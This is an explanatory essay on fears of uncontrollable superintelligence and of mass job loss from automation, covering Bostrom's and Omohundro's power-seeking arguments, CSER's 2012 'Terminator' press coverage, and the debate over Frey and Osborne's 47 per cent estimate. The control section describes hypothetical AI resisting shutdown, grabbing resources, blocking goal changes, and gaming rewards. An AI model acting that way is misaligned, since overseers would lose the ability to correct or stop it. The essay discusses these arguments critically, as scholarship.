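# Fear of superintelligent machines and of mass job loss: how scientists, research centres and popular culture have presented both since 2010

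## The two fears and the arguments behind them

Two fears have long been part of public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that people will build a machine they cannot control, and that it will destroy humanity or leave people with no say over their future. The other is that machines will do most work more cheaply than people can, leaving most people without a job or a decent wage.

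The two fears rest on different arguments, but they are easily confused because both suppose a machine that matches or exceeds human ability at nearly everything, and the same writers have often voiced both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, includes mass unemployment in a survey of dangers that extends to existential threats. The fear of losing control is about what a machine would aim at, so a system that reliably did what its makers meant would not bring it about. The fear of losing work is about prices and wages, and machines that work exactly as intended could cause that loss. Either outcome could occur without the other. Economists can study two centuries of machines entering workplaces, but nobody has observed a machine taking power from humanity, so the case for that danger rests on thought experiments, mathematical models and the odd behaviour of small systems.

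*Superintelligence* means a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, so permanent subjection to machines would count even if everyone survived. *Technological unemployment* is lasting loss of work caused by machines replacing labour faster than new jobs appear. A job's *exposure to automation* is the degree to which machines could technically do its tasks. An exposed job will not necessarily disappear, because a machine may be able to do a task but cost more than a person, as the economist Pascual Restrepo points out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). *Framing* means presenting an issue so that some causes, dangers and remedies stand out more than others. For example, a newspaper that presents AI as a possible rebel leads readers to think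 about off-switches and bans, while one that presents it as cheap labour leads them to think about taxes and retraining.

### How people could lose control

The argument begins with a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. A goal here is the result that the system's choices steadily push towards, whether or not the system has wishes or feelings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) took intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He argued that such skill can serve almost any goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island, so making a machine cleverer does not by itself make its goals better. His later book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public.

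Small AI systems have already learned goals their designers did not intend, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects examples. Some designers rewarded the wrong thing, as with an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Even when designers reward the right thing, a system can learn a similar but different goal. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to collect keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests.

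The next step is the claim that survival and resources help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated this with a robot built only to win at chess. The robot can't win games once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to take extra computers and energy, because they would help it win. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, likened the result to a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence and added that a system would also have reason to stop people from rewriting its goal, because it would then stop working towards its present goal. A system needs no survival instinct to behave this way. Bostrom compared this to filing tax returns, which most people do without having a drive to do it.

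Self-improvement is also useful for almost any goal, because a system that improves its own algorithms performs better at everything it does from then on. Omohundro expected such a system to treat any barrier its designers put in the way as another problem to solve. If each improvement makes the next one easier, the system could quickly pass beyond human understanding, before anyone had noticed the fault, let alone corrected it.

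Thorstad sets out a fuller version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the world by 2070. The first three are that powerful systems that act on their own will be possible and affordable, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that building ones with the right goals will be much harder than building ones that merely look good enough to use. The other three are that some of the faulty systems will seek power over people, that this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. The conclusion depends on all six claims, and critics have disputed most of them. Some doubt that the machines will be feasible by 2070, and a few deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe.

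Lately, though, philosophers have most closely examined the step from "power would be useful" to "the machine will take it". Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that many intelligent systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument for that claim. To counter the worry about badly specified goals, he reports asking the chatbot model GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer fast, and then asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such models understand what people want from them, but weaker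 evidence about what a far more powerful system would do, since Bostrom's point about intelligence and goals allows for a machine that understands human values perfectly well and does not act on them.

The claim also has a mathematical form. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about simple artificial worlds in which an agent can, for example, either shut down for good or enter a room that leaves it further moves. If the values the agent attaches to the outcomes are shuffled in every possible way, entering the room beats shutting down in at least as many shuffles as the reverse. On this view, most goals favour staying switched on. Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would now enter that network and stay there. So either the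 danger has an easy fix, or counting shuffles does not predict what a real system would do. He thinks, reasonably, that a sophisticated system would see through the trick, but anyone who agrees has to give up the counting argument as well.

Other philosophers concede more. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagined agents with randomly chosen desires and found that rational choice would still push them towards certain actions, such as keeping their desires unchanged, much as Bostrom had supposed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim about power but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Those are the agents people fear, so the exception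 makes the fear harder to dismiss, and much depends on whether self-improvement could ever give a system that much power.

### How machines could take the work

The economic argument also has several steps, but two of them work against the fear. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers the share of income that goes to workers. It also cuts costs, which can raise the demand for labour in the remaining tasks. Meanwhile, other inventions create new tasks that people do better than machines. In the nineteenth century, weaving was mechanised, but new jobs also appeared for machinists, conductors and managers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations whose titles or tasks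 had changed.

Employment grows when sales grow faster than output per worker. In a made-up example, a mill's 100 weavers each make 10 metres of cloth a day, and the mill sells all 1,000 metres. A new loom doubles each weaver's output to 20 metres, and competition halves the price. If sales then rise to 1,500 metres, the mill needs only 75 weavers. If sales double, it still needs 100, and if they triple, it needs 150.

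Real mills have gone through both phases. According to Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies that the work required more than three times as many people. Cloth had been expensive, and people had many uses for more of it. Once they had most of what they wanted, further price cuts led them to buy only a little more. The American industry that weaves broad cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign trade accounts for some of that fall.

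If the mill keeps 75 weavers, 25 people need other work, and whether they find it depends on new tasks. Workers' total pay across an economy also depends on new tasks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which workers receive 60. If automation raises output to 110 but cuts the workers' share to half, their total pay falls to 55. If new tasks then bring the share back to 60 per cent, which is not guaranteed, total pay rises to 66. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, over the three decades before they wrote, automation displaced labour faster than in earlier decades and new tasks offset less of the displacement. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews this research and describes new work as historically important but "not automatic".

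Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can, might leave displaced workers with no new jobs to move into. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) observe that new jobs are largely new combinations of very small, old tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a new occupation, but deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the answer and judging whether to try again are all things people did before. A machine that can already do each small task can do the new job as soon as someone invents it. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages then depend on whether human tasks have an upper limit of difficulty. If they do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If there is always a large enough supply of harder tasks, wages can rise for ever. In an intermediate case, a burst of automation drives wages down, and they recover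 later, after investment in machines has made labour scarce again. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priests and judges, and with enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing.

Restrepo starts from a different point and reaches a gentler result. In his model AGI can do all work, but doing so uses computing power that has other uses. A person's wage ends up at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace them, and average wages are higher than before AGI. Computing power might go to fusion energy or asteroid defence instead, leaving "large parts of the labor market unchanged", according to a passage from the paper quoted in Fortune (2026). But pay stops growing with the economy. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so several billion people total at most about 10^28, compared with perhaps 10^54 for all computers in the very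 long run. Labour's share of income shrinks towards nothing, and the owners of the computers receive almost all the rest. By the same figures, today's computers, at about 10^21, fall far short of humanity's combined brains, so the result describes a distant limit, with no date given for reaching it.

Both models let wages adjust until everyone who offers work finds it, so they predict low pay or a shrinking share of income for workers rather than technological unemployment in the strict sense. Mass joblessness would require a further condition, such as wages that cannot fall, or pay so low that people stop looking for work. Talk of "mass job loss" tends to blur the distinction between joblessness and lower earnings.

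### Earlier versions of both fears

The two fears appeared together in a play written before the first electronic computer was built. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a factory makes artificial workers so cheap that people no longer need to work, and the workers then rise up and kill nearly everyone. Ten years later, the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote about the loss of work alone, and he was hopeful. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) told readers that they would hear a great deal about "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. He expected living standards to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and thought a fifteen-hour week might share out the remaining work. Project Syndicate's *Economic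 Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his forecast of an end to the need for work "far off the mark".

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had both fears. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that a machine may act too fast for people to step in, so they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. A few years later, in *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". The statistician I. J. Good also raised both concerns. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined people teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a better one. The better machine would also have to advise governments on the unemployment that its robots caused. Good guessed that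 this would happen in 1978. His better-known 1965 paper added, in a passage that Gizmodo reprints, that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. That paper grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

Good's predicted date was far too early. But he also expected that, even if machine intelligence had a limit, computers would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed. AI programs now do all of these things.

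## The Cambridge centre that the press called "Terminator studies", 2012

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind the internet phone service Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that he had heard AI might be dangerous but had never met anyone who found the matter so pressing, least of all someone from the software business. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, who had long warned that new technology might wreck civilisation. He introduced Tallinn to Rees, and in 2012 the three proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

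The founders' statement lists AI alongside biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and extreme climate change. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) reprinted it five months before the robot headlines. The founders wrote that the seriousness of these risks was "difficult to assess" and called for more research. Tallinn and Price worried most about AI, while Rees worried most about biology. But when io9 asked Rees which technology concerned him most, he said it was too early to pick one.

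Price's case for taking AI seriously is simpler than Bostrom's or Omohundro's. People dominate other species because of their intelligence, he wrote, but human intelligence has to fit through a birth canal and run on something like 1,000 calories a day. Machines face neither limit. Price answered the objection that computers will never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime by saying that a machine could do neither and still control the environment better than people do. He asked those who expected AI to stall to say where. If a machine can match a fish or an early mammal, what does biology do next that no machine could? These arguments make the danger hard to rule out but do not show how likely it is, and Price put no probability on it. In the Associated Press report *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), he called it "a reasonable prediction" that intelligence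 would escape the limits of biology in this century or the next. He had seen no strong case for Tallinn's level of pessimism, nor any compelling grounds for confidence.

### What the newspapers made of it

On Sunday 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced the project in a press release that was mostly about AI. It begins with I. J. Good's ultra-intelligent machine, mentions that Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and repeats Tallinn's remark about cancer, as something he felt "in his pessimistic moments". But there are no robots in it, and the danger it describes is that machines would be indifferent to people. Price's example was the gorilla, which is dying out because people arrange the world to suit themselves, without any hostility to gorillas.

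BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had a picture of the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film, above a caption about machines turning on humans. Its last line says that the centre will launch the following year, "survival of the human race permitting". The story reported the scientists as saying that it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns of a potential robot uprising, but the uprising was the BBC's paraphrase. In Hui's report for the Associated Press, Price said that since nobody knew how serious the risks were, or the time scale, "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". The BBC's opening list of what the centre would study leaves out AI, though further down the story gives the founders' view by quoting Price's warning about "machines that are not malicious".

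Other outlets went further, often by copying one another. Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), in India, took its story from the Daily Mail. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) relied on the BBC and added the phrase "Terminator style". The Sun's version reached American readers through Fox News' *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University* (2015). That article reports the 2012 announcement despite its later date, and includes two stills from the film. The Register turned Tallinn's remark about how he sometimes felt about his own death into the headline "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer".

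The best count of the pictures comes from *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a discussion on the forum LessWrong during the same week. One participant checked 16 stories and found a Terminator picture in eight and a mention of the films in eleven. Only Coghlan (2012), in New Scientist's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, had no Terminator picture and no reference to HAL, the computer in Kubrick's film, or to the actor Arnold Schwarzenegger. Even Coghlan put "robots that escape our control" first in his list of dangers. The proportions are rough, because the 16 were stories that forum members had happened to link, and Google News listed 119 sources at the time. Editors could choose other pictures. Inquirer's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) and Dawn ran the same Associated Press text, Inquirer with a photograph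 of a German research robot and Dawn with one of the Cambridge campus.

In 2012 the fear of superintelligent machines reached the public without the fear of mass job loss. Neither the founders' statement nor the press release mentions unemployment, and the BBC and the Associated Press did not bring it up. In the Fox News story, Price observes that machines already outdo people at flying, driving and financial trading. People do all three for a living, but he concludes that humanity might lose control of the planet.

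Rees took the coverage cheerfully. The WNYC Studios radio programme *On the Media* introduced him with a clip from *The Terminator*. He told the programme that the news had "all the ingredients of a good story" and that the generally positive response had amazed him. The presenter, Brooke Gladstone, suggested that journalists cover risks according to the potential mayhem, with little regard for likelihood. Rees agreed, and said this was why academics should work out which risks deserved attention, since those most appealing to journalists "may be the least probable ones". Asked which risk he considered least probable, Rees, one of the centre's three founders, named the runaway computer, the danger in the headlines, but added that he did not know.

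### Does a silly picture make people dismiss a risk?

Price had expected ridicule. He told the Associated Press that people regarded the subject as "flakey", and in the press release he warned of the added danger of leaving real risks outside serious investigation for "sociological reasons". He wanted to use Cambridge's name to make the subject respectable. But the university's respectability also made it funny that Cambridge was studying killer robots.

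A commentator at Oxford generalised this worry, describing a mental short cut he called the silliness heuristic. He argued that people cannot examine every claim they meet, so they sort claims by surface features. They ask whether a claim sounds absurd, whether knowing the answer would be useful, and whether taking an interest would make them look foolish. A serious claim also looks ridiculous when it appears beside a ridiculous one. Editors want a picture that everyone recognises, so they illustrate stories about dangerous machines with the Terminator, even when the researchers have explained that they mean something else. Other outlets copy the story, and readers and journalists form their impressions from the copies. Those impressions shape the next story, and people end up laughing at the risk before anyone has estimated it.

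The argument's claim about what people should do is stronger than its claim about what they actually do. If an asteroid might hit the Earth and experts gave very different odds, most people would pay astronomers to find out, because either answer would be useful, but nobody would pay for a study of the danger from summoning demons. The commentator placed AI nearer to the asteroid because informed people disagreed about it, and held that the effort spent checking a claim should depend on how likely it seemed at the start, how much it would matter if true, and how much later work the answer would save.

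When everyone alive is at stake, almost any story seems worth investigating, so it is hard to know where to stop. One possible cut-off is a risk of one in seven billion a year. With seven billion people on Earth, an extinction risk of that size amounts to one expected death a year. But it takes a lot of work to show that a risk is that small. If each argument against it is 99.9 per cent certain and the arguments are independent, three of them leave a one in a billion chance that all are wrong. That is still too high, so a fourth is needed. Nobody can do this for every odd idea, so everyone needs some quick way to dismiss claims. Quick dismissal has sometimes been right about AI, since anyone who dismissed Good's date of 1978 in 1962 was right about the date.

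There is little evidence from 2012 of how people actually responded. Under Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI*, one reader called AI the least likely of the four listed threats to kill everyone, "seeing as it doesn't exist". That reason for dismissing the threat did not depend on the Terminator comparison. BioEdge's *Universal bereavement, an inspiring achievement* opens by likening the project to the comic songs of Tom Lehrer, but its joke is about extinction in general. There was also a positive response, which surprised Rees.

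Images from films could also have the opposite effect. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. *Not built to think about AI* illustrates this with a 1978 study whose subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed sixteen times as many. A well-remembered film about machines taking over could likewise make a takeover seem more likely. The last three words of the title *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) suit this possibility. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became CSER's executive director, seems to have held a similar view. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he called the ideas in the Terminator films "entirely unrealistic" but said they "cause a great deal of worry".

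A picture can make a danger feel more likely and also make an interest in it less respectable, so both effects may be real. Researchers could have tested this with the Associated Press story by showing readers the same text beside a picture of a Terminator, a laboratory robot or a college lawn, then asking how likely they thought the danger was and, separately, whether a university should study it. Nobody seems to have tried this at the time, so the claim that the headlines did harm remains a plausible guess.

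### From headlines to a working centre

The centre did not yet exist when the newspapers wrote about it. In the LessWrong discussion, Ó hÉigeartaigh, then project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that CSER had no staff and was still raising its first funds. He called the week's coverage a deliberate "media splash". He disliked the Sunday Times article but thought it was good that the term "existential risk" was spreading.

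Nine months later the founders were still looking for long-term funding. In January 2013 they had applied with the Oxford institute to the European Research Council for a five-year programme. The bid had passed two rounds, and if it succeeded they hoped to hire a full team the following spring. A humanities centre in Cambridge had agreed to house the project, and Tallinn was paying for lectures, workshops, fundraising and part of a manager's time. In September 2013 The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* described a "loose coalition of scholars" whose advisers now included Hawking. In the headline, the newspaper also asked why the film star Bruce Willis was missing, and it listed hostile computers fifth among six dangers.

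According to *About us*, the first postdoctoral researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started in September 2015, almost three years after the headlines. The team later grew to fourteen. In 2015, Scientific American was still introducing the centre with a scenario in which robots take over the earth.

University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a submission to the national exercise that grades British research, credits the centre with helping to create a parliamentary group on future generations. It also cites a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which the centre wrote with the Oxford institute and which recommended more care before publishing risky results. In early 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed publishing some of its work, and the submission attributes the delay to that recommendation. Universities write these submissions to claim as much influence as they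 can, so it is clearer that the delay followed the report than that the report caused it. Still, by then the centre was doing ordinary policy research, despite the "Terminator studies" label.

### The other centres, and who paid

CSER is one of a small group of research institutes and non-profits that study existential risks or try to reduce them. The same few names recur among their founders and donors.

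| Centre | Founded | Founders | Main funders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins | Private donors, including Peter Thiel; Open Philanthropy | Active in 2025 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | Several, including Elon Musk | Closed April 2024 |
| CSER, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Tallinn; Templeton World Charity Foundation; Future of Life Institute | Active in 2026 |
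| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others | Elon Musk; Vitalik Buterin | Active in 2025 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | Huw Price (first director) | Leverhulme Trust | Active in 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks, Oliver Zhang | Open Philanthropy | Active in 2025 |

The Leverhulme Centre grew directly out of CSER. The University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* records that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped develop the proposal that won £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The new centre was meant to study AI more broadly, including its benefits, and later ran a project on the stories people tell about AI. Both centres are now part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023.

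Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute fared worse and closed, though not for lack of donors. In its closing statement, the institute said that the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom spoke of "death by bureaucracy", The Oxford Times reported. In its final report, quoted by Cherwell, the institute accepted some of the blame because it had neglected university politics. Oxford's statement, reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down*, thanks the researchers but gives no reason for the closure.

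Critics of the field have looked more closely at its donors. Thiel made his first fortune at PayPal, Tallinn at Skype and Buterin from the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Open Philanthropy mainly gave away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute 10 million dollars for research on keeping AI beneficial. That year he also gave the Oxford institute £1 million for AI research and helped to found OpenAI. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, another developer of advanced AI. The critics see the field as a mixture of philosophy, technological fantasy and corporate interest, in which people who profit from AI help decide which of its dangers scholars study.

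A donor can have this effect without dictating any findings, simply by paying for staff to work on one question while others go unfunded. Price's own story fits the criticism rather well, because he came to the subject through a wealthy engineer who was already spending his time, as Price put it, talking to philosophers in taxis. The field was also so small that a single gift could change a great deal. Bostrom told io9 that the Cambridge project, if it succeeded, might raise humanity's total effort on such questions by about a fifth. CSER again depended on a donor in 2023, when a million-dollar grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for a five-year director's post. The institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records that the centre could not have recruited a director without this support. Tallinn had co-founded both the institute and CSER.

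However, Rees had written a book on these dangers in 2003, years before he met Tallinn, and he defended the centre on the grounds that hardly anyone else was doing the work. If academics stayed away, he told *On the Media*, "flaky scare mongers" might take over the subject. Large sums also came from charities with no technology business to protect, including Leverhulme and Templeton. CSER also studies other dangers, even if its donors wanted a centre devoted to AI. In the grant record, the papers it singled out from its 2022 output concern extreme climate change and volcanic eruptions. Its present director, S. M. Amadae, is an expert on nuclear security, and the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reports that in 2026 the centre launched a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the idea that donors controlled CSER, but the criticism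 may still apply to the field as a whole, since several of the other centres in the table work mostly or entirely on AI.

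## The Oxford programme behind the 47 per cent estimate and the book Superintelligence

The Oxford Martin School, a research school within the University of Oxford, set up the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology in 2011 and funded it until 2015. This small programme worked on both fears. *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, published by the school, lists two works as selected research: Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

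Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as director of the programme from 2011 to 2014, when he also ran the Future of Humanity Institute. Frey, an economist, held a fellowship in the programme. Osborne worked in Oxford's engineering department on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, so nobody has to write out every rule. The programme and the department together hosted the workshop on machines and employment that the paper draws on. In their acknowledgements, Frey and Osborne thank Bostrom for his suggestions, along with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who wrote for his institute, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later ran the Cambridge centre. They also thank labour economists such as Claudia Goldin, so the list shows that Frey and Osborne talked with Bostrom's group, but not that his group shaped the estimate. The institute later listed *The future of employment*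 on its website.

Despite these ties, Frey and Osborne left superintelligence out of their estimate. They came closest to the subject when they discussed whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer. Citing a 2008 report by Sandberg and Bostrom, they judged this unlikely to work within a decade or two, but said the effect on employment would probably be vast if it ever did. They also cited research from Bostrom's institute on past predictions about AI as a reason not to say when engineers would solve the remaining problems.

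### How they reached 47 per cent

Economists had long held that computers replace people in routine work, where a programmer can write down the rules. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had removed that limit. In 2004 two economists had given a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of a task that nobody could reduce to rules, but in 2010 Google announced that it had built self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task unless it required dexterity in cluttered surroundings, creativity, or social skills such as persuasion and care.

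To turn this idea into numbers, Frey and Osborne asked a group of machine-learning researchers to help them judge 70 occupations. Using job descriptions from O*NET, an online database developed for the US Department of Labor, the group decided whether the best existing computer-controlled equipment could do all of an occupation's tasks, given enough data. Frey and Osborne included only occupations they felt confident about. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted 37 occupations marked yes, including cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants. Doctors, clergy and waiters were among those marked no.

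Frey and Osborne then described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings that measure the difficult abilities, such as originality, negotiation and manual dexterity. On the dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low and open-heart surgery is high. A program called a classifier used the 70 answers to work out how these ratings go together with a yes or a no. It gives each occupation a hidden score, *f*, on the assumption that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores, and converts the score into a probability:

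P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where e is about 2.718.

A hidden score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Frey and Osborne ran the program on 702 occupations, including the original 70, and kept its results where they contradicted the group's answers. Surveyors, for example, got a probability of only 0.38, though the group had called them automatable. The group had called maids and housekeeping cleaners not automatable, but their probability came out at 0.69.

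Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the group's answers for the other half, using a hundred random splits. Given one occupation the group had labelled automatable and one it had labelled not automatable, the program would rate the first higher about 89 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The group's answers therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the test could not show whether they were right, because it measured only how well the program reproduced them.

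Finally, Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 0.7 and as low risk if it was below 0.3. They added up the people employed in each group and found 47 per cent in high-risk occupations, 19 per cent in medium-risk ones and 33 per cent in low-risk ones.

The choice of line matters a great deal. The table shows an imaginary town of 100 workers. The probabilities are Frey and Osborne's, and the numbers of workers are made up.

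| Occupation | Probability | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 0.009 | 20 |
| Janitors | 0.66 | 15 |
| Delivery drivers | 0.69 | 15 |
| Retail salespeople | 0.92 | 30 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 0.98 | 20 |

With the threshold at 0.7, the salespeople and clerks count as high risk, so the headline figure is 50 per cent of the town's jobs. The drivers fall 0.01 below the threshold, so their jobs are not counted. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 raises the figure to 80 per cent, and raising it to 0.95 reduces the figure to 20 per cent, although the work itself has not changed.

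The real figures also depend on where the line is drawn. Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, repeated the count and found 64 per cent of American jobs at high risk with the line at 0.5, 48 per cent at 0.7 and 31 per cent at 0.9. Their figure at 0.7 differs slightly from the original 47 per cent because they left out the self-employed. Frey and Osborne had no special reason to choose 0.7.

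### From exposure to a forecast

Frey and Osborne measured exposure to automation. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their figure does not account for wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance or any jobs that new technology might create.

Elsewhere in the paper they were less careful, describing the high-risk jobs as ones that could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with a first wave of automation replacing most transport and office-support workers, then a slower period before a second wave. But a probability of 0.9 that machines can do a job does not indicate when an employer will buy them. Coelli and Borland add that the two waves are probably a by-product of the method. The formula tends to push probabilities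 towards 0 or 1, and the group had divided the 70 occupations almost evenly, so a gap in the middle was likely however automation actually proceeded.

People repeated the number without its qualifications. Kelly, a former director of the Resolution Foundation, a British research organisation, called it the "killer fact" in a debate about the end of work, repeated by politicians, business leaders and respected economic institutions. Researchers also applied the American probabilities to other countries, and got 35 per cent for Finland and 59 per cent for Germany. Coelli and Borland found that other works had cited the paper more than 4,100 times by August 2019.

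The university's own publicity blurred the distinction too. It advertised Frey and Osborne's public seminar *Replaced by robots?* (2014) by asking readers whether they would one day lose their job to a robot, and told them that nearly half of American jobs could be susceptible "over the next two decades". The Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019) calls the estimate a "startling prediction".

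In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) complained that people had taken their 47 per cent estimate to imply an "employment apocalypse". They pointed out that the same calculation in 1900, when farming employed over 40 per cent of the workforce, would probably have produced a similar figure. Farming now employs less than 2 per cent, yet most people have work. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who equates exposure to automation with unemployment, but it is less helpful on timing, because the change in farming took most of a century and the 2013 paper referred to a decade or two.

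### Why other researchers found 9 and 14 per cent

The best-known rival estimate came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), three economists at a research centre in Mannheim, working for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they objected that Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. They had given retail salespeople a probability of 0.92, but only 4 per cent can do theirs without either.

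They therefore used an international survey in which workers report the tasks they do. The survey sorts people into broad occupational groups, so each American worker in it matched several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The researchers estimated how these probabilities varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics, repeatedly giving more weight to whichever probability fitted each worker best, and used the result to give each worker a new one. Only 9 per cent of American workers ended up with a probability above 0.7. The average across 21 countries was also 9 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent in South Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

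Much of the drop came from workers moving towards the middle of the scale. If dealing with customers lowers all the salespeople in the imaginary town from 0.92 to 0.65, the headline figure falls from 50 to 20 per cent, even though their probability is still well above one half. So a figure of 9 per cent does not mean that the other 91 per cent are safe.

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, made a new estimate for the OECD using the same survey but finer occupational groups and measures closer to Frey and Osborne's difficult abilities. They gave 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries a probability of automation above 0.7, which IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) gives as more than 66 million workers. Another 32 per cent of jobs fell between 0.5 and 0.7. Like Frey and Osborne's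 higher figure, the 14 per cent was reported as a forecast of job losses rather than a measure of exposure. Robotics and Automation News did this in the headline *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018), although the article quotes an OECD director's warning about "considerable uncertainty". IZA World of Labor made the same mistake, though to reassuring effect, when it reported that fewer people were likely to lose their jobs.

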